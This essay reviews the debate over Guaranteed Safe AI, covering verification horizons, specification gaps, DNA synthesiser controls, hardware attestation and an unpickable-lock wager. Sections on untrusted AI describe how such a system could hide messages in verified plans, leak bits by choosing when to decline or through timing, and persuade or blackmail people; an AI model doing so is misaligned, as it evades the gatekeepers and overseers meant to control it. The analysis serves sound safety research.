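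- A proof of convergence shows that a calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran long enough.

Ammann is right that there are many degrees of confidence between certainty and guesswork. But a proof of convergence doesn't establish whether the present estimate is correct, and she warns that the estimate may have missed an important possibility. She places such proofs at levels 6 and 7, below the level the framework requires for strong guarantees. The framework's formal definition of a guaranteed-safe system nevertheless allows an "asymptotic guarantee", so a developer could meet the definition with an estimate that is still wrong.

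Dickson overstated this looseness when he said that even level 0 technically counts as guaranteed safe, because the definition requires a quantitative guarantee and level 0 has none. He thinks progress is more likely at the lower levels, which he expects to look much like today's tests and filters.

### How long a guarantee lasts

Dickson also expects that any guarantees about physical behaviour will hold only "over short periods of time". Ammann says nobody yet knows how far ahead verification will be possible. She argues that short guarantees could still be very useful, because a system can keep running as long as the AI supplies a newly verified plan before the old one expires.

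A shorter plan is easier to verify but leaves less time to verify the next one. Suppose a proof takes 10 minutes for a one-hour plan, and that this time quadruples with each extra hour. A three-hour plan takes 160 minutes to verify, so the next proof would be ready before the current plan ends. A four-hour plan takes 640 minutes, so the system would have to shut down long before the next proof was ready.

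The risk of failure also adds up over repeated approvals, as it does over repeated uses. A system that receives a new plan every hour gets 8,760 approvals a year. Keeping its yearly chance of failure below 1%, without assuming that failures are independent, means limiting the chance of failure to about 1 in 876,000 per approval.

Short guarantees have a further weakness, because a series of safe steps can lead to a situation where no safe step remains. Suppose an AI system is driving a car towards a wall at 20 metres a second, and the brakes can cut its speed by 5 metres a second every second. If the verifier only checks that the car won't hit the wall within the next second, it will still approve driving on when the wall is 21 metres away, even though the car needs 40 metres to stop.

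Ammann's remedy is the black-box simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative baseline controller. The verifier only checks that the system stays recoverable, meaning the baseline controller could still bring it back to safety, rather than proving that the advanced controller will always be safe. By her account, this check needs to look at least two time steps ahead. If two more steps under the advanced controller could take the system out of the recoverable region, the baseline controller takes over at the next step.

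For the car, suppose each step lasts one second, the baseline controller simply brakes, and the advanced controller can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second every second. A car moving at v metres per second is recoverable if the wall is at least v²/10 metres away. Starting from 20 metres per second, the car can cover at most 44 metres in two seconds and reach 24 metres per second. It would then need another 57.6 metres to stop, so the advanced controller may continue if the wall is at least 101.6 metres away. If the wall is closer, the brakes take over one second later, and the previous check has already shown that the car will be recoverable then.

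Each check covers two seconds, but together the checks protect the car for the whole journey. They give no information about how the advanced controller works, but none is needed because they allow for the worst it could do. This is a good answer to Dickson for systems that have a safe state within reach.

Somebody still has to show, either in advance or by a new calculation at each step, that the baseline controller succeeds from every state that counts as recoverable. That is easy for a car that only has to stop. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its baseline controller must be able to find somewhere to land, possibly an hour away.

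Some outputs have no recoverable states. A backup controller can't recall a computer virus or make people forget a published design. For these outputs, the relevant period lasts as long as the effects do, even if the AI runs for only a second. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to include all potential future effects that matter to the specification. A two-second check meets this requirement for the car, because braking ends the danger, but wouldn't for an AI that designs bridges, whose mistakes might not appear for decades.

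### Is "guaranteed" the right word?

Ammann writes that GSAI "does not promise '100% safety'". Her critics answer that the name implies it does, and some supporters agree. A commenter on her post who works on GSAI and sees it as one imperfect layer of defence among several wrote that, if others share this view, the word "guarantee" makes the name a misnomer. In another forum exchange, a critic complained about a proposed experiment to test whether a malicious AI could hide messages in its designs. The critic said that a successful experiment would show only that nobody had yet found a way for the system to be unsafe.

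Martinez Suñe defends the name "guaranteed safe" as an ambitious goal. He argues that defining it clearly helps people judge current methods and measure progress, even if the strongest version proves impossible. Dickson welcomes that use of the framework. A clear goal can be useful before anyone reaches it, but the name describes the systems as already guaranteed, and the definition lets developers use the name when they have only an estimate that will eventually converge.

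Mathematicians are used to conditional guarantees, since every theorem has assumptions, but a customer or legislator is more likely to read "guaranteed safe" as a promise about what will happen. The phrase leaves out the conditions and the time limit. For the water tank, the full guarantee is that it will hold at most 90 cubic metres for the next ten hours, as long as the pump works and no more than 5 cubic metres an hour flow in.

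## Writing down what counts as safe

An engineer wrote down that the water tank must never hold more than 90 cubic metres, so that is what the proof shows. Suppose the pump empties into a stream, and nobody recorded that pumping during heavy rain floods the cellars beside the stream. The gatekeeper would then approve plans that flood the cellars, even if every line of the proof were correct and every statement in the world model were true.

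Critics use the term "intent-specification gap" for the difference between what people mean by "safe" and what the formal statement requires. The gap matters more when a capable optimiser does the planning. A human operator who saw the rain might hold off out of common sense, but an AI system looking for the cheapest plan will use any plan the specification allows. Researchers call this pattern Goodhart's law, meaning that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it.

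### Doing what the owner wants and harming nothing else

A commenter on Dickson's essay, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, distinguished two things to prove about a program. One is that the program does what its owner wants. Such a proof might cover a single property, such as never running two motors in opposite directions at once, or a complete description of the program's behaviour. The commenter thought complete descriptions were not yet practical but were well within reach of improved versions of today's techniques.

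The other is that the program harms nothing else. A program with internet access might send a database server a series of ordinary requests, each harmless on its own, that together trigger a fault nobody has found in the server's old software. To rule this out, the prover would have to know about every fault in every system the program might reach.

The first proof has to cover every input to a program whose code the prover has. The second also has to cover every other system, including those whose code the prover has never seen. Testing wouldn't cover every case even for one server. If the server accepts 100 kinds of request, there are 10^20 possible sequences of ten requests, and trying a million sequences a second would take about three million years. The prover could avoid the problem by requiring that the program affect nothing at all, but such a program would be useless.

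Software can avoid this problem. If the database server had its own proof that no sequence of requests could break it, the programs that contact it wouldn't have to be proven harmless to it. The second task would then reduce to the first, with the server's owner responsible for the proof, and the commenter didn't expect such proofs to be especially difficult. Omohundro's plan for proven infrastructure works like this, but it protects only systems that someone has rebuilt, which rules out things nobody can rebuild, such as a stream or a human mind.

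### Dietterich's objection about open worlds

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and emeritus professor at Oregon State University, put the problem more generally in a comment on the forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. "Safety in an open world cannot be proved," he wrote. His *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) describes the open world as containing unknown failure modes and new categories and behaviours.

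Dietterich's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation among situations like those a system has already encountered, and he considers that problem solved. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, including ignorance of what kinds of thing exist. A car can be cautious around an unfamiliar object only if it detects that the object is unfamiliar. Its software turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a novelty detector checks whether that list is far from those of familiar images. If a kangaroo and a roadside bush get almost the same numbers, no detector using those numbers can tell them apart. Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that a representation will separate everything new from everything known.

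He added that the car must predict how the things it sees will move. Toddlers, deer and people riding newly invented vehicles may move in ways its developers did not anticipate.

The post's author agreed with the general claim but thought it didn't affect the narrower task of designing cars that don't cause accidents. People call someone a safe driver even though another car could hit them. On this view, the specification should forbid causing harm but need not guarantee that no harm will occur.

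The author's example was a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the rules as minimum requirements for every self-driving car. One rule sets the distance that a car must keep from the car ahead:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

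Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to react, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or more. The car in front brakes at B or less. If both cars travel at 20 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8, the required distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

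The formula turns part of "drive safely" into something a gatekeeper can check, but only by assuming limits on what other road users do. If the car in front hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the car behind needs about 54 metres to stop, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

A critic in the comments objected that such a proof holds only in an extremely simplified world, because the road might be slippery, the software might misread its layout, or a pedestrian might not behave as the rules assume. The post's author replied that the 2017 paper does cover pedestrians, by requiring that a car be able to stop before it comes within 50 centimetres of one, but accepted that the rules don't cover every case, and added exceptions to the post for lightning strikes, meteors and pedestrians who jump into the road.

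Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how much researchers could reduce the assumptions. The post's author liked the idea and changed the title to match. Dietterich's standard is better than asking whether a system is provably safe, because it lets people compare two systems that both have valid proofs. For example, a car proven safe even on icy roads has a stronger guarantee than one proven safe only on dry roads.

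The author also recognised that a rule forbidding only the harm a system causes would not cover an AI system that explains how to make a biological weapon, because the system would be enabling someone else to cause the harm. For such cases, the author would model the rule on laws against assisting an attack, and would accept that the system would refuse many harmless requests.

### Ammann's replies

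Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dietterich's sentence and answers it together with the gap between intent and specification. Its replies address that gap better than they address the open-world problem.

She begins by saying that a specification only has to forbid certain states of the world model, not describe human values. Engineers don't have to agree on what makes a good life to specify that a tank must not overflow. This is a good answer to the claim that guaranteed-safe AI (GSAI) requires solving ethics first.

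It doesn't answer Dietterich, because engineers can forbid only what the model's variables describe. If the model has no variable for the water in the cellars, they can't write a specification that forbids flooding them.

Engineers can do better by listing what is allowed and forbidding everything else. A rule against hitting cars, cyclists and pedestrians leaves out kangaroos. A rule that the car may enter only space that its sensors show to be empty, and that will stay empty, covers kangaroos and new kinds of vehicle. But the stricter rule may make the car useless. A person running at 4 metres a second from behind a van parked one metre from the car's path will be in front of the car a quarter of a second later. A car that takes half a second to react won't have begun to brake, so a specification that takes such a runner into account would never let the car drive past a van parked that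 close.

A commenter on the driving post expected that any gatekeeper controlling a car would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or permit actions that nobody could prove were safe. In another forum discussion, a critic made a similar prediction about AI systems that must act safely under a whole range of candidate specifications, which the framework allows when people are unsure which specification is right. The critic expected such a system to do nothing, or to keep the world on whichever path seemed least harmful.

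Ammann would also separate safety from performance. Engineers can then treat the task as a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a target while avoiding forbidden states. For the tank, the target might be a level below 40 cubic metres by the tenth hour, and the forbidden states are all levels above 90. A mistake in the target may waste electricity, but a mistake in the forbidden states may cause a flood, so reviewers can check the forbidden states most carefully. If a system has a reliable backup controller, engineers can shorten the list of safety requirements further by requiring only that the backup could still recover. This leaves fewer requirements to get right, but someone still has to know which hazards to include.

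She next suggests having narrow AI systems look for gaps in a draft specification by generating surprising consequences of it. For example, a system might show the engineers that their draft permits running the pump for all ten hours. If no water flowed in, only 10 cubic metres would remain, perhaps too little to fight a fire. The engineers would see that they had forgotten to set a minimum volume.

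Automated searches of this kind already find failures in learned systems. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes AdvSim, a tool that alters the paths of other road users in a simulation until a self-driving system fails. Its changes increased collisions by 376%. After developers retrained the system on the failures, collisions fell to 17.7% of cases. In another example, a guided search tested runway-detection software, and 57.2% of the situations it tried caused failures, compared with 0.6% of situations chosen at random.

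Though these tools search systems rather than specifications, a search of specifications would have the same strength and weakness. AdvSim can move the road users in its simulation in ways no engineer thought of, but it can't add a kind of road user that the simulation can't represent. An AI system that reads widely might suggest adding kangaroos, which would be a real improvement, but nobody could prove that its list of road users was complete.

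Ammann argues that many people can inspect formal specifications, propose changes and keep a record of versions, and that the public can help decide which risks are acceptable. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on a written list of principles, where it isn't clear how the principles affect what the model does. She adds that most other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between what people intend and what they specify.

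Open review could well have saved the cellars, because the people living beside the stream would probably have asked about them. It is less useful against the fault in the database server, since no reviewer knows about it. The comparison with other approaches is also fair, but as with world models, anyone who offers a guarantee has more to justify.

None of these replies shows how to prove safety in an open world. Ammann doesn't claim they do, since she describes GSAI as safety engineering for advanced AI, not a complete solution to alignment. Allowing only listed states comes closest because it closes off part of the world. That is practical for a fenced pumping station but much less so for a car on a public street.

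Dietterich would instead treat safety as something that people must keep maintaining. He draws on Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which compares safety to a control problem like keeping a vessel at the right temperature. The controllers are the organisations that build and run the system, along with regulators and elected officials. The disturbances include new kinds of situation, but also budget cuts and the loss of experienced staff, which he says are often the biggest threat. He wants organisations to treat anomalies and near misses as early signs of unknown failure modes, and to keep redesigning the system in response.

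This approach is compatible with proofs, which can cover the known hazards while the organisation watches for new ones. The driving post mainly objected to making the proofs wait for the search for new hazards. It argued that secure code is worth writing even though it doesn't stop criminals from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

### Answers that leave the AI no choice

The hardest harm to specify is harm through persuasion, such as when an employee is persuaded to reveal a password. Ammann includes this harm in the problem that GSAI should solve. The AI systems she has in mind may be unsafe to talk to directly because they might model human psychology and exploit it.

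A gatekeeper keeps such a system from talking to people directly, but a verified solution can still carry a message. Steganography is the hiding of information in details that look irrelevant, such as the order of parts in an engineering design. Even in the pumping example, where the pump is either on or off in each of ten hours, there are 1,024 possible plans. The tank stays within its limit in the 848 plans that run the pump for at least four hours, in any order. An untrusted AI could use each of these 848 plans as a code for a different message.

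The amount of information depends on the number of choices. One bit is the information in a single choice between two options. If k answers are acceptable, the AI can submit any of them or decline to answer, so it has k + 1 options and can convey up to

log₂(k + 1) bits.

This is about 9.7 bits for the 848 safe plans. It would be exactly 10 bits with 1,023 acceptable answers and 1 bit with only one.

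Ammann therefore proposes that the AI prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit.

The engineers can bring the tank problem into this form by tightening the specification. If every hour of pumping costs the same, the cheapest safe plans run the pump for exactly four hours. There are 210 such plans, so choosing among them still takes about 7.7 bits. If the specification also requires the pumping to happen as late as possible, only one plan remains, with the pump off for six hours and then on for four. The proof of uniqueness is short, because only one plan puts all four pumping hours at the end.

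For many tasks, it would be much harder to write a specification that only one output satisfies. Any computer program has endless variants that behave identically, such as copies with an extra line that does nothing. The specification could ask for the shortest program, but there is no general method for proving that a program is the shortest that does its job, and several programs might tie for shortest.

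Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the entropy of the AI's choice, which is the average amount of information the choice conveys. An AI that picks the same plan 99 times out of 100 conveys little on average. But the gatekeeper receives only the chosen plan, which doesn't show how likely the AI was to pick another. With an untrusted AI, the safe assumption is that it is equally likely to pick any option, which brings the limit back to log₂(k + 1).

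Small amounts of information also add up. An AI asked a thousand questions, each with a unique answer, could convey up to 1,000 bits by choosing when to decline, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text. Other signals, such as the time or energy the AI uses to answer, could carry more information that a limit on the choice of answers wouldn't cover.

In a separate forum discussion, a supporter of GSAI proposed a looser safeguard against hidden messages. Developers would train the AI to prefer simple solutions and to choose evenly among equally simple ones. The supporter expected this to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A critic replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving information out, and doubted that reducing any one simple quantity would guarantee safety. The critic also argued that letting an AI help in ways nobody had considered would allow it to cause harm in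 such ways too.

Requiring a unique answer limits what the AI can choose, but the answer may still be harmful. Suppose a political campaign asks which of ten misleading advertisements would change the most votes. The question may have only one correct answer, which leaves the AI at most one bit of freedom, but that answer would still help the campaign mislead voters. Whoever writes the specification has to rule out the question, which requires a formal account of manipulation.

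### The request for a model of human psychology

A commenter on Ammann's post, who had studied program synthesis as part of a PhD, asked her how someone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI to exploit it. The commenter expected GSAI to fail here unless it meant not building such AI systems, and thought its advocates should say so directly if it did. If the plan was to use the systems only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers, the commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work those tasks make up.

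No proponent answered either question in that discussion. Another commenter interpreted the article to mean that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, N, and that each person may receive at most N one-bit choices from the AI. This commenter pointed out that nobody knows a good value for N, that it would probably differ between a minute and a year, and that drugs and disease also affect people's minds.

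A model in which a person might do anything after reading any message would be sound, but a gatekeeper that relied on it could never approve a message. A useful model must rule out some reactions, which requires evidence about how every reader would respond to messages that a very capable AI might invent. Limiting how many bits the AI can send avoids the need to understand its messages, but it assumes that short messages are harmless, and even a single "yes" can do damage if someone has asked whether to launch a missile.

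The supporter who proposed training for simplicity came close to answering the commenter's question about not building such systems. The supporter wrote that until researchers solve the harder problem of aligning AI with human values, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people have agreed on in advance. General-purpose chatbots that capable would have to wait. The supporter thought that many narrow uses, each with its own specification, could still produce world-changing economic growth, but gave no figure for the share of work they would cover.

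Ammann similarly concedes that GSAI is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their combined behaviour predictable. Suppose each of a million households has a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in the next 15 minutes. If they decide independently, the number of kettles will almost certainly be within 1,500 of 100,000. A power company can plan for that, even though nobody can predict what one household will do with similar confidence.

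Persuasion can also undermine this calculation's assumption that households act independently. If an AI system sends all the households the same convincing message, they may all switch on their kettles at once. A model that is accurate for ordinary demand could then fail, even though the kettles and the power grid had not changed.

Ammann writes that for chatbots, natural language is such an open domain that "formally specifying safety seems intractable". She agrees here with Dickson, who had argued that nobody should expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform people. Ammann's reply therefore does not support the 2023 paper's example of an AGI that provably never lies.

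Hatfield-Dodds complained in his comment that advocates exclude natural language when discussing whether GSAI is feasible, but call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that GSAI is important. He acknowledged that the two arguments often come from different people. The complaint still has merit, because millions of people use language models that produce text for them to read, and Ammann's concession leaves that use without a guarantee.

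## DNA synthesisers and locks as test cases

A DNA synthesiser looks easier to make safe than a chatbot. It takes a sequence written in four letters and makes the molecule that the sequence describes. Nearly everyone also agrees that it must not help anyone start an epidemic. Both founding papers use it as an example, and Dickson made it one of his main examples in reply. In much of the argument that followed, the participants misunderstood each other because they had three different guarantees in mind.

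### What the guarantee might cover

The most ambitious guarantee is a proof that each submitted sequence is harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a terrorist group that has a laboratory make a virus. With provably safe infrastructure, they write, an AI would produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans", and "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a similar example, in which an AI system verifies whether a sequence's "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". The system's world model would have to describe how molecular structures cause disease.

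A blocklist is a weaker requirement. Someone lists known pathogens, and the proof shows that the machine can't make anything on the list. A commenter on Dickson's essay quoted the 2024 paper as proposing "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Tegmark and Omohundro write that physical security requirements would "prevent rogue DNA synthesis", which fits a blocklist, although they don't define "rogue".

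With an approved list, the machine makes only what an authority has approved. The 2023 paper also supports this reading. Its provable contracts are rules that secure hardware enforces before a device acts. They can work by "checking cryptographic signatures", and the paper lists DNA synthesisers among the devices that need them. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to data centres, where secured hardware would stop "unauthorised applications from using compute".

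| Guarantee | What someone must prove | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness proof | This sequence will not harm people | Whether the model of biology is right |
| Blocklist | The machine never makes a listed sequence | Whether the list contains every danger |
| Approved list | The machine makes only approved sequences | Whether the authority approves only safe ones |

There are 4^100, or about 10^60, possible DNA sequences of 100 letters, and nearly all of them would be on neither a blocklist nor an approved list. A blocklist would permit these unlisted sequences, including any dangerous ones that nobody has identified yet, while an approved list would forbid them, including any useful treatments that nobody has submitted. Only a proof of harmlessness is meant to sort the safe unlisted sequences from the dangerous ones, which is why it alone needs a model of biology.

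### Dickson's case against proving sequences harmless

Dickson asks what it would take to calculate the conservatively specified bound that the framework paper mentions. Somebody would have to define harm completely, and a sequence could cause harm in more than one way. Even for one kind of harm, a new virus, he believes that the only way to predict its effects precisely is to simulate the virus and an entire human body for years.

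He measures the distance to that goal against a 2022 simulation, in which researchers at the University of Illinois modelled 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal cell", which has about 2 billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. Dickson puts the number of cells in a human body at 36 trillion, and a year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating one body for one year would therefore require about 10^18 times as much simulated cell time, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one.

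The commenter who had described a hidden fault in a database server reached a similar conclusion. The commenter wrote that ruling out every indirect threat from a piece of DNA is the same kind of task but far harder, because people can at least reproduce software's behaviour exactly.

Hatfield-Dodds raised the opposite concern, that a rule would forbid too much. In a comment under Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list, he invited readers to try writing a world model and safety specification for a biology laboratory, blocking unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt is a biologist whose talk on securing DNA synthesis Tegmark and Omohundro cite. Nobody in that discussion attempted it.

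### Three replies to Dickson

One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man. The commenter agreed simulating whole bodies would work if anyone could do it, but said the framework involves checking narrower questions, citing the line about "certain pathogens". But Dickson was answering the framework paper's own example, which calls for a bound on the risk of any given sequence. The charge would be fair if he had been discussing blocklists, since a machine can compare a sequence with a list without simulating anything.

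Omohundro replied that he wanted proofs "at a much simpler and lower level". He agreed that AI can't yet tell whether a sequence is harmful. But he objected that suppliers currently sell synthesis machines with no controls on what the machines can make, while biohazard laboratories need a committee's approval for risky work. He proposed building at least that much control into the machines. An authority would sign each sequence it considered safe, and the hardware would make only signed sequences. The signature might come from a government database of safe sequences or from a committee that oversees new research.

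Elsewhere in the thread he listed "determining which DNA sequences are safe" as one of the "magical" tasks that critics attack. He wrote that formal methods might one day help with some of these tasks, but that the tasks were not the early uses he and Tegmark had in mind.

This answers Dickson's argument about simulation, because the proof Omohundro wants contains no biology. It also sets aside, at least for now, the AI described in the 2023 paper, which produces only designs proven safe for humans. The authority decides whether a sequence is harmful, and the proof remains valid even if the authority is wrong.

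Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AGIs to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and they warn that giving a few people too much power makes those people targets. A committee that signs DNA sequences would be such a target. A provable contract could require signatures from, say, five of its nine members, so that an attacker would have to win over five people instead of one. But if five members signed a dangerous sequence, the machine would make it without violating the contract.

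Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends judging the sequences themselves, arguing that Dickson demands precision that safety doesn't require. Predicting how many times a particular person will cough after catching a virus might well take an impossible simulation, but showing that a virus can't infect people at all might take much less, because it has to get into human cells to infect anyone. A screen could model only that step and reject every sequence with a significant potential to help with it, which would make the screen a sound overapproximation that errs towards rejection.

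Her reasoning is valid, because ruling out a step that infection requires also rules out infection, without simulating a whole body for years. Somebody would still have to show that the model of this step never misses a dangerous case. The screen also covers only part of the framework paper's specification, which mentions toxic chemicals as well as pathogens.

Ammann admits that the screen would reject some useful gene therapies. Even a low rate of false alarms would affect many customers. With a 5% false alarm rate, a supplier that receives 10,000 harmless orders a month would reject 500 of them.

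She therefore sketches a larger system, which she calls a "civilisational immune system". Researchers would look for antibodies to neutralise each threat the screen flags, and machines would block a flagged sequence only if no antibody could be found. Hospitals and clinics would be able to make the antibodies, and a network would monitor for the threats. She says the system is beyond current capabilities.

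The larger system would also give a weaker guarantee than the screen alone. Synthesisers could make a potentially dangerous sequence as long as an antibody existed, so people's safety would depend partly on how quickly the monitors noticed an outbreak and hospitals responded.

Omohundro and Ammann defend different proposals in reply to Dickson. Omohundro would replace the harmlessness proof with an approved list, while Ammann would keep the proof but make it easier. Neither reply supports the other, but one machine could use both ideas by making whatever passed Ammann's screen and sending everything else to Omohundro's committee.

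### How a buyer knows which machine the proof describes

A list of approved DNA sequences works only if the synthesiser enforces it. Suppose a laboratory buys a synthesiser that comes with a proof certificate. A small program can confirm within seconds that any machine built to a certain design will refuse unsigned sequences. But the certificate does not establish that the laboratory's machine was built to that design.

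For his fifth limitation, Dickson asks, "How do we know that the machine described by the proof is *this* machine?" Its circuits might differ from the ones in the proof because of a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. To find out, the buyer might have to take the machine apart down to its smallest components and compare them with detailed plans, but that much access would create security risks. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems will need "intensive, continuous physical inspections", which he doubts that leading AI companies would accept.

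Dickson disputes Dalrymple and colleagues' claim that proof certificates could help rivals cooperate with "minimal trust" because everyone could audit the specifications. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify because each side could verify what the others were doing. That comparison also supports Dickson's argument, since inspectors verify nuclear agreements largely by visiting facilities, measuring material and sealing equipment.

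### Signatures that identify a machine

Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has changed the proof. She doesn't describe a procedure, but a common one uses digital signatures. The signer creates a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Changing a single letter of a signed message makes the signature invalid.

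A manufacturer could use this as follows:

1. The factory puts a different secret key into each machine's control chip.
2. It signs a statement that this key belongs to a machine of the proven design, running the proven program.
3. The buyer sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the buyer checks both signatures.

Because the number is new each time, a counterfeit machine can't pass by replaying an old answer. The procedure also works remotely. A suitable chip can also sign a report of which program it is running, so a remote user who trusts the chip can check whether the proof is about that program. Dickson's claim that a user has "simply no way" to verify a proof about a remote system is therefore too strong.

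Tegmark and Omohundro point to existing hardware with related functions, including Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions. Ammann mentions flexHEG, a proposal for hardware that would enforce agreed rules on AI chips. FlexHEG is part of a wider approach called hardware-enabled governance, in which the chips themselves help apply regulations or treaties.

Such hardware could also ease Dickson's worry about secrecy. Ammann suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a company could show that its computers had stayed below an agreed limit on training without publishing the training program. The proof would still depend on hardware that counts the calculations correctly.

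A valid signature shows only that whoever answered has the secret key. If an attacker extracts the key, a machine of any design can give the same answer. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the keys that Intel's secure hardware used to identify itself. A commenter on Dickson's essay called today's secure enclaves "probably good enough" because most never face a truly determined attacker. The commenter added that hardware provably safe from someone with physical access would be so valuable that developers needn't wait for a disaster to create demand.

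### Sensors that erase the keys

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on zeroisation to protect the keys, which means erasing them when sensors detect tampering. A device might measure temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A precise contract would specify which readings should trigger a warning to other devices on the network and which should erase the keys.

They list this as an open research problem. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, which would require a model of everything an attacker could do to the device. They also note that anyone able to set off the sensors could use them to disable the machine. Accidents could also set them off. If each of 10,000 machines had one false alarm every 1,000 days, ten machines a day would lose their keys. Less sensitive sensors would cause fewer false alarms but make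 attacks harder to detect.

Erasing keys stops an attacker only if the attacker needs them. A thief trying to use a synthesiser might bypass the control chip and operate the rest of the machine directly. Omohundro says the protection therefore has to be part of the device's core operation. The 2023 paper suggests using fuses or other components to disable the hardware when someone breaks in, and in some cases destroying dangerous materials as well.

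### What the buyer still has to trust

Sensors and signatures can protect a machine after it leaves the factory, but they can't show that the factory built it correctly. Ammann acknowledges that real confidence also requires trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro give a good example of how a chip can be unsafe despite a valid proof about its design. Researchers described an attack in which someone adds a single hidden capacitor to a chip. A rarely used instruction charges the capacitor, and enough repetitions open a backdoor. The proof would remain valid because the capacitor isn't in the design. Ordinary tests would probably miss the capacitor too, unless they repeated that instruction often enough.

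The paper proposes protected manufacturing and a reliable record of where each device has been since it was made. It also calls for "design for transparency", which means building hardware so that available sensors are guaranteed to detect a certain level of physical alteration. Until such hardware exists, inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips. A sample of 300 from a batch of 10,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip if 100 had been altered, but a 3% chance if only the chip meant for one particular customer had been.

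Protected manufacturing also requires that the factory's own machines be trustworthy, as well as the machines that made them. At some point people have to rely on inspection, or on several independent suppliers who are unlikely to cheat in the same way.

Dickson's fifth limitation therefore holds, but in a weaker form than he stated. If the keys stay secret and the tamper sensors work, inspectors don't have to keep checking every machine, but they still have to inspect the factory, and the buyer has to trust their report.

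### A lock that nobody can pick

Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list includes a much smaller test of proofs about physical objects, a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Developers would model the lock and the ways of picking it, then verify human designs or have AI generate new ones. The project needs a model of metal parts and of what an attacker can do to them, but not of biology or the human mind.

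Many locks contain a row of pins, and the correct key lifts each pin to the right height. With five pins and six possible heights for each, there are 6^5, or 7,776, possible keys. Someone who can tell only whether a whole key works might have to try them all, but someone who can feel when each pin is right needs at most 5 × 6 = 30 trials.

Omohundro proposes removing this feedback by physically separating the part of the lock that senses the key's pattern from the part that checks whether the pattern is correct. An attacker could reach only the sensing part, which would contain no information about the correct key. Today's locks sense and check the pattern together, which he says lockpickers exploit.

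A commenter pointed out that any proof would depend on the definition of "mechanical picking" and on an accurate model of the physics, and asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick. Omohundro agreed that a security claim always applies to a specified class of attackers, and said he would like locks that resist such a device too. For the most important infrastructure, he would assume an attacker who can do anything that the laws of physics permit.

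### The wager

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that several of the listed projects would not succeed by the end of 2026. He predicted that nobody would attempt the lock, or that an attempt would fail in design or manufacture or produce a lock that could be picked. He also praised the proposal as "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". One defender of the list declined to bet, explaining that they thought the projects should happen but were not predicting that they would. A co-author of the 2024 framework accepted the bet on the lock.

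They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless a formally verified design for a mechanical lock exists, the verification shows that nobody can pick it mechanically, and someone has made at least three consistent copies.
- If the locks exist, the co-author wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick one by the end of 2027 and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
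- If it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or if nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one, each side gives half its stake to a charity they both accept.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that are secure against picking, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study the design in advance.

The co-author asked why one working lock wouldn't be enough. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock people can make only once isn't practical, and that a contestant might damage the only copy during a public challenge, such as the one he had suggested holding at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. A member of the team that runs LessWrong agreed to settle disputes, probably by following the team's majority vote.

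The two sides did not define picking. One commenter wanted them to agree on a definition in advance. Another answered that much of the project's difficulty lay in finding a definition without loopholes, so the arbiter should judge whichever definition the proof used. The minimum number of keys shows why the definition matters. Someone who tried a thousand keys at ten seconds each would open the lock in under three hours without any skill, so the definition would have to either include or exclude this method.

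The co-author staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. At those odds, and ignoring the charity outcome, the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the lock has more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of succeeding. Accepting it therefore didn't require the co-author to think success was likely.

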